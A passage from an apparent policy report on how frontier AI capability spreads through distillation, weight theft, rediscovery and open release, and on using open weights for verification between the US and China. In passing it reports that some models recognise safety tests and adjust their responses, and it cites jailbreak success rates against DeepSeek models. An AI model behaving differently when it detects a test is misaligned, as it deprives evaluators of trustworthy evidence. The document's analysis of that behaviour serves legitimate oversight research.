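If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges would contain about 6.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on roughly 2,000 times as many. Fine-tuning a model of V3's size on the exchanges would take about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 6.8 billion tokens).

A small set of expert answers can greatly improve a model that already has broad knowledge, so the token count alone is not enough to determine how much those answers contributed. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to results. MiniMax allegedly collected nearly four times as many exchanges from Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot has the stronger model.

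Nathan Lambert judged in Interconnects that distillation contributed little to K3. The September advisory, published later, contradicts him but does not estimate how much worse K3 would have been without the American data. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a broader explanation than the agencies do, attributing China's closeness to the frontier to a combination of talented researchers, gaps in the chip controls and distillation.

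The evidence best supports the view that distillation saves Chinese companies time and money in post-training, but that they build the underlying models with their own chips and researchers. Nobody has published an experiment that measures the saving by training the same model with and without answers from American models.

American companies can reduce distillation. Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working together to stop it. The agencies suggest that companies share intelligence about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers. Blocking accounts one by one achieves less. For example, one network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

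Anthropic thinks action against both distillation and chip smuggling might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit from both policies, and the estimate does not separate their effects. The only complete defence against distillation is to withhold a model from customers, which costs the developer its income from that model.

### Rediscovery and staff who change jobs

Followers could keep advancing even if nobody stole or distilled anything. Interconnects traces one part of K3's architecture to gated delta networks, a technique researchers introduced in late 2024. By the summer of 2026, Alibaba's latest Qwen models had a related design, and Nvidia's Nemotron models had a similar mixed architecture. These companies could build on the same published ideas without access to one another's models.

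DeepSeek's R1 shows how hard it is to separate independent invention from copying. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1 and its training method four months later. US agencies say that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek may have done both, since a company can invent part of a method and use a rival's answers to speed up the rest.

Rediscovery requires a large cluster because a developer has to test ideas as well as do the final training run. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, chip controls can slow rediscovery in China, but they don't slow American or European rivals.

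Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and that many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. An engineer may also remember which experiments failed, which can save a new employer a lot of computing. Governments and companies have few ways to stop this. Most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

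### How the channels compare with open release

| Channel | Who gains access | How soon | How complete the copy is | How many recipients | Whether anyone can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone with suitable hardware | The same day | Complete | No limit | Only before release |
| Theft of weights | A capable state, or a criminal or insider at a poorly protected company | As soon as the theft succeeds, perhaps before launch | Complete | Usually one | Partly, though not yet against the most capable states |
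| Distillation | A company with a good model and chips of its own | Weeks to months after the original goes on sale | Partial | Six companies in the US accusation | Partly, or fully by withholding the model |
| Independent rediscovery | Developers with large clusters | Months for the closest rivals | A comparable model, not a copy | Perhaps a dozen or two | Only with limits on chips and research |
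| Staff movement | The new employer | Months | Methods, not the model | One employer at a time | Hardly |

Apart from open release, theft is the only channel that delivers the whole model. Theft could be more dangerous than release in one respect, because a state could steal a model that its developer considered too dangerous to sell. But only open release can deliver a near-frontier model directly to thousands of people who could neither build nor steal one.

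### Who would get the capability either way

The argument that capability would spread anyway is strongest for China, which has several developers close to the frontier, a large pool of researchers, and intelligence services that may well be able to steal closed weights. A ban on open release might delay China by a few months or force it to risk an intelligence operation, but the ban could not be relied on to keep China from getting the capability. Amodei has similarly argued that state-backed distillation matters more than open weights for the competition with China.

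Smaller states differ in their ability to steal models. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so North Korea might steal a model that it could never train. It would still need enough chips to make much use of the model. A country with neither strong hackers nor a large AI company gains much more from being able to download open weights.

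Small groups gain the most from open weights. A terrorist cell or a minor criminal gang is unlikely to steal weights protected by SL3 security. It could query a closed model through a false account, but the developer can refuse to answer and close the account. Distillation doesn't remove the need for open weights, because the group must already have a capable model to train. Stanford's Alpaca was cheap to build only because its makers already had LLaMA's weights. Cheap distillation by outsiders depends on earlier open releases, so it is a poor reason to think those releases make no difference.

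Suppose, using invented numbers, that three capable states each have an 80% chance of obtaining a dangerous closed model and 1,000 small groups each have a 1% chance. If the developer keeps the weights private, an average of 2.4 states and 10 groups obtain the model. If the developer publishes them and everyone can find the hardware, all three states and all 1,000 groups have it. Publishing therefore adds an average of 0.6 states and 990 groups.

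The ban's value therefore depends on which danger it is meant to reduce. It does little to limit a military rival, but it could do a great deal to prevent a biological attack by a small group if the model gives real help with one. Keeping weights private also matters less if a published model already has the dangerous ability, as was the case with the attack code that led to Fable 5's suspension.

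The delay may also be longer than Lambert suggests. Open models trail closed ones by months because large developers train them and publish the weights. If all those developers kept their weights private, a small group would have to wait until it could afford to train an equivalent model itself. By the earlier estimate for GPT-4, that could take about five years. Lambert is right that a ban in one country would gain much less time, because of the weakest-link problem.

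### When someone publishes the copy

Theft and distillation usually give a model to few recipients, but any of them can publish what they obtain. If the US agencies are right, this has already happened in part, with Moonshot training K3 on answers from Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic did not sell in China. K3's weights were due to be released 48 days after Fable 5's launch.

Anthropic argues that publishing a distilled model multiplies the risk because the capability then spreads beyond any one government's control. But K3 did far worse than the best American models in the British and American hacking tests, so if distilling Fable 5 contributed to K3, it did not transfer that level of hacking ability.

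Anyone who stole a model's weights would get all its abilities. A government that wanted to keep its advantage would have little reason to publish the weights, but an insider with a grievance or a state that wanted to ruin the victim's business might.

These cases weaken the claim that only open developers can cause uncontrolled spread. They also show that controlling publication still matters after a leak, because a government may be able to stop a company from publishing a distilled model even if it cannot prove where the training data came from. Only the Chinese government could stop a Chinese company in this way. An American ban on open weights would not have stopped Moonshot, though better protection of Claude might have made K3 somewhat weaker.

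### Copying during a pause

If leading developers paused, copiers would have no new abilities to copy from them. Copiers evidently value the newest abilities: when Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers from its models, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. A leader that paused would still sell its last model, though, so followers could go on learning from it.

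The earlier calculation of the lead after a pause assumed that copying stopped on the first day. A fuller one lets it fade as the follower runs out of things to copy. Let G be the leader's advantage, measured in months of normal progress. Suppose the follower makes i months of progress each month through its own work and kG months through copying, so it learns more when it is further behind. With the leader moving at normal speed, the gap stays constant when i + kG = 1. During a pause in which only the leader stops, it changes at this rate:

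dG/dt = −(i + kG)

If the leader stops after holding a steady six-month lead, how far the follower closes the gap depends on how much progress it can make alone. A fully independent follower (i = 1) catches up in six months. One that makes half its progress alone (i = 0.5, k = 1/12) catches up in about eight months and then moves ahead at half the normal speed. One that only copies (i = 0, k = 1/6) is still 2.2 months behind after six months and 0.8 months behind after a year. These figures are illustrations, but they show that a leader counting on its rivals to depend on it needs to know how much they do before it stops for long.

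According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Those terms would have to specify whether distillation counts as training. The fine-tuning run calculated above would fall well below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, so a follower could pause its large training runs and keep copying the leader's existing model.

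Theft would become more attractive during a pause, because a stolen model would stay at the frontier until training resumed. The leader would also have more reason to protect its weights. RAND expects the strictest security measures to reduce productivity, which would hurt a company that has stopped training much less than one in a race. But RAND thought these measures might take five years to develop, so a six-month pause would be too short, and only a long one could bring the leading developers near SL5.

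Anthropic's policy suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime would no longer need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That may be true of companies under the same regulator, but it is much less plausible for the United States and China. Each country's intelligence services would keep trying to get into the other's laboratories to find out whether they were secretly training a stronger model.

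## How open weights could help states monitor one another

When a country's AI developers publish their models' weights, a rival government can download the models and test how strong they are without using spies. Supporters of open weights argue that this makes agreements between rivals easier, because each side can check some of the other's claims without asking permission. The argument works well for finished models but poorly for training, which most of the proposed limits restrict.

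### How governments test a rival's published model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported on it on July 8. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's API. They checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics tests they used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who lacks such instructions can easily underestimate a model.

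The testers could keep tests such as PortBench secret because they ran the model themselves. A developer that received the tasks through an API could log them and train its next model to solve them.

The testers also saw how the model behaves without the filters that a hosting company may add. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks. On a paid service, a filter might have blocked those tasks, and the testers would not have seen how the model itself responded.

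Censorship, too, could come from either the model or the service. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI found similar patterns in DeepSeek's models when it ran them locally, so the censorship appears to be part of the models.

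A downloaded file also stays the same, whereas a developer can change a hosted model at any time. If China disputed an American result, a university in a third country could rerun the test on identical weights. This works only for public tests, because outsiders can't repeat private ones. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its set of tests in advance, which at least kept it from picking those the model did badly on.

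Testers can learn about a model's abilities without having its weights, as they did with Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only a selection of hacking tests. They based K3's overall hacking score on a single set of tasks, so it was less certain than other models' scores. The tests still showed that K3 was weak at hacking.

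Answering other questions requires the weights. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a Singapore laboratory scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% and GLM 5.1 at 39% for recognising a safety test and adjusting their responses. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell whether its good behaviour would continue outside the test. With the weights, the evaluator can find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this on GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, and the institute lists such research among the benefits of open weights.

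Governments have not yet made full use of this access. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### What a published model leaves out

James Landay of Stanford HAI objects that people who download a model still can't see how the developer built it or what data went into it. They usually have to rely on what the developer tells them. For example, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which happened to contain many answers written by OpenAI models. The statement is directly relevant to the distillation dispute, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the weights.

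The weights don't give a reliable figure for training compute either. Anyone can count the parameters, but the file doesn't clearly show how many tokens the model was trained on. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists the amount of text used in training as "Undisclosed".

Suppose a developer publishes a model with 10 billion parameters and declares that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, the run took 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's cap. If the developer really used 45 trillion tokens, the run took 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and broke the agreement, but the file is the same size. The longer run would probably produce a better model, but so would better training methods, and estimates of how fast those methods improve differ too widely for inspectors to tell which was responsible. They would need records from the chips to check how much compute the run used.

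A published model shows the minimum that a country can build, but not the maximum, because its developers or government may have stronger models that they haven't released. Interconnects notes that Alibaba historically kept its largest models closed and sold access to them through its cloud business. A government may also be training models for its army in secret, as Amodei fears.

A state could mislead others by publishing selectively. It could look harmless by releasing only old models, or by deleting the sensitive modules from a new one and keeping the full version. It could also tune a model to popular tests to look stronger than it is. For now, companies publish mainly to win users, so they have good reason to release impressive models. If governments started treating published models as proof of compliance, developers and their governments would have more reason to be selective about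 what they released, and the evidence would become less trustworthy.

An agreement that ended publication would remove this source of information. American officials would have to rely on paid access, intelligence and whatever inspections the agreement allowed. They would lose the most information under a speed limit, because a series of releases shows roughly how fast a rival's models are improving. They would lose less under a pause, because a developer secretly breaking the rules would be unlikely to publish the resulting models.

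The United States also benefits more than China at present, because it can examine China's strongest known models on its own servers, while China can do this only with weaker American models, such as gpt-oss.

### Publication as a confidence-building measure

Confidence-building measures are steps by which rival states show one another what they are doing, to lower mistrust. Cold War examples include direct telephone lines and invitations to watch military exercises. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that adapted the idea to AI. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, system cards, labels that show where content came from, joint exercises, and shared datasets and tests. Such measures are often voluntary, so governments can start small and build towards formal rules.

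The list does not include publishing weights. Shoker and colleagues liked system cards, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results, partly because nobody outside the company needs access to the model. But a rival has to trust the card, and would need the weights to check many of its claims. Shoker and colleagues also warn that access to weights makes it easier to attack a model with hidden instructions, which gives a military good reason to keep its own models secret.

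*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) discusses the Open Skies Treaty as an example of rivals reducing uncertainty. Its members fly unarmed aircraft carrying agreed sensors over one another's territory, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft first. Publishing a model's weights likewise lets rivals examine the model themselves, but the publisher cannot control who examines it or what they do with it afterwards.

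Nuclear arms treaties protected each side's own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Scher and colleagues borrow this language for the MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort alongside the joint one. Testing a rival's published models would fit easily into such an effort. Unlike satellite monitoring, though, it depends on the rival continuing to publish, and a government could order its companies to stop if relations got worse.

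Whether testing builds confidence between states depends on how governments present the results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced tests in which DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese regulators could have used that finding. But the announcement described the tests as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was much more even-handed. For example, it noted that publicly known attacks never hijacked the model. Reports like that are more likely to persuade a rival that testing benefits both sides.

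Even good communication channels fail when one side sees no use in them. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite the view that the Chinese military saw such transparency as a disadvantage.

### The proposal for American and Chinese cooperation

In June 2026, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the United States and China begin their cooperation on AI with open-weight models. Loke studies Chinese AI governance, and Casper is a computer scientist who works on safeguards. They argue that researchers anywhere can check whether a published model meets a standard, so neither government has to rely on blind trust.

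They also think the two governments want similar things. Both promote open models for economic reasons, and a serious incident could turn the public in either country against them. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, and a think tank linked to the government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. China has continued to support openness since the proposal. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the chair's statement from July's World AI Conference in Shanghai endorsed "responsible" international open-source ecosystems.

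Loke and Casper propose starting with regular meetings of technical and policy experts rather than a treaty. If those went well, the group could draft shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later discuss red lines for closed models. They recognise that either country might be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

An American proposal for limits could look like an excuse to hold back Chinese companies. Hedlin argues that this suspicion would be weaker if America also had open-weight models at the frontier, because both governments would then be accepting comparable limits. Amazon's Ergo still trails Moonshot's best model, so the balance Hedlin wants does not yet exist.

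American policy has not helped either. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Washington's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, to comply with American safety rules. That would give China a reason to negotiate, though it might also confirm the suspicion that safety rules are a trade barrier. He thinks cooperation between the two countries can last if it stays narrow and technical, and notes that they already work together against online scam centres.

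The proposal's claim about verification holds for some rules but not others. Suppose both countries required developers to remove certain knowledge of virology from their models and to show that it stays out after a set amount of fine-tuning. Each country could download the other's models and repeat the fine-tuning. This would show whether the other country keeps its word, which would help in deciding whether to sign a larger agreement. But the check would come too late to prevent a dangerous release, and checks of this kind can't verify a compute cap or a pause.

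### Sharing weights with inspectors only

According to UK AISI, open weights increase transparency and let many people test a model, but they also let harmful capabilities spread quickly and irreversibly. Publishing weights is a poor way for states to monitor one another, because a rival's testing institute needs only one copy and publication makes unlimited copies available. Independent researchers can catch mistakes that both governments miss or prefer to ignore, but that hardly justifies publishing a model that could help someone make a virus.

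Governments could get much of the same information with fewer copies.

| Arrangement | What the other state can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Capabilities, safeguards and internals, as often as it likes | Everyone else gets the model too |
| Copy for a foreign testing institute | The same | The rival state now has the model |
| Tests on a neutral or jointly guarded machine | Capabilities, and internals if the terms allow | Both sides must trust the machine |
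| Access through the developer, with filters off | Capabilities and unfiltered behaviour | The developer sees the questions and could substitute another model |
| System card | Whether the developer's claims fit together | The claims may be false |

Friendly parties can already get access to closed models with the filters off. UK AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can have the filters on closed American models disabled to test what they can do, and CAISI has tested such models in the same way. These institutes therefore know a lot about models whose weights are not public. But American companies would not readily offer a Chinese institute the same access, and sending it a copy of the weights would defeat the purpose of keeping them closed.

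Tests on a guarded machine suit rival states better. The developer would load the weights, the foreign testers would bring their questions, and neither would take away the other's material. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without the owner handing it over. Building a machine that both Washington and Beijing trust would be much harder, for the same reasons that inspecting training records is hard.

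Test questions can be as sensitive as the model being tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers may expose national security information, and that joint projects can give a rival useful skills or a chance to plant backdoors. They consider research on verification methods and shared protocols better suited to cooperation. The two countries could therefore start by agreeing on how to run and report a test, using a published model that both already have, and leave the most sensitive questions to each country's own experts.

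Restricted testing could also come before publication. An institute would test the model with and without its safeguards and record a digital fingerprint of the weights. If the model passed, the developer could publish it, and anyone could compare the fingerprint to confirm that it was the version tested. This would delay each release somewhat, but both governments would learn about a dangerous model while the developer could still withhold it. They would learn nothing this way about models that a developer never submitted.
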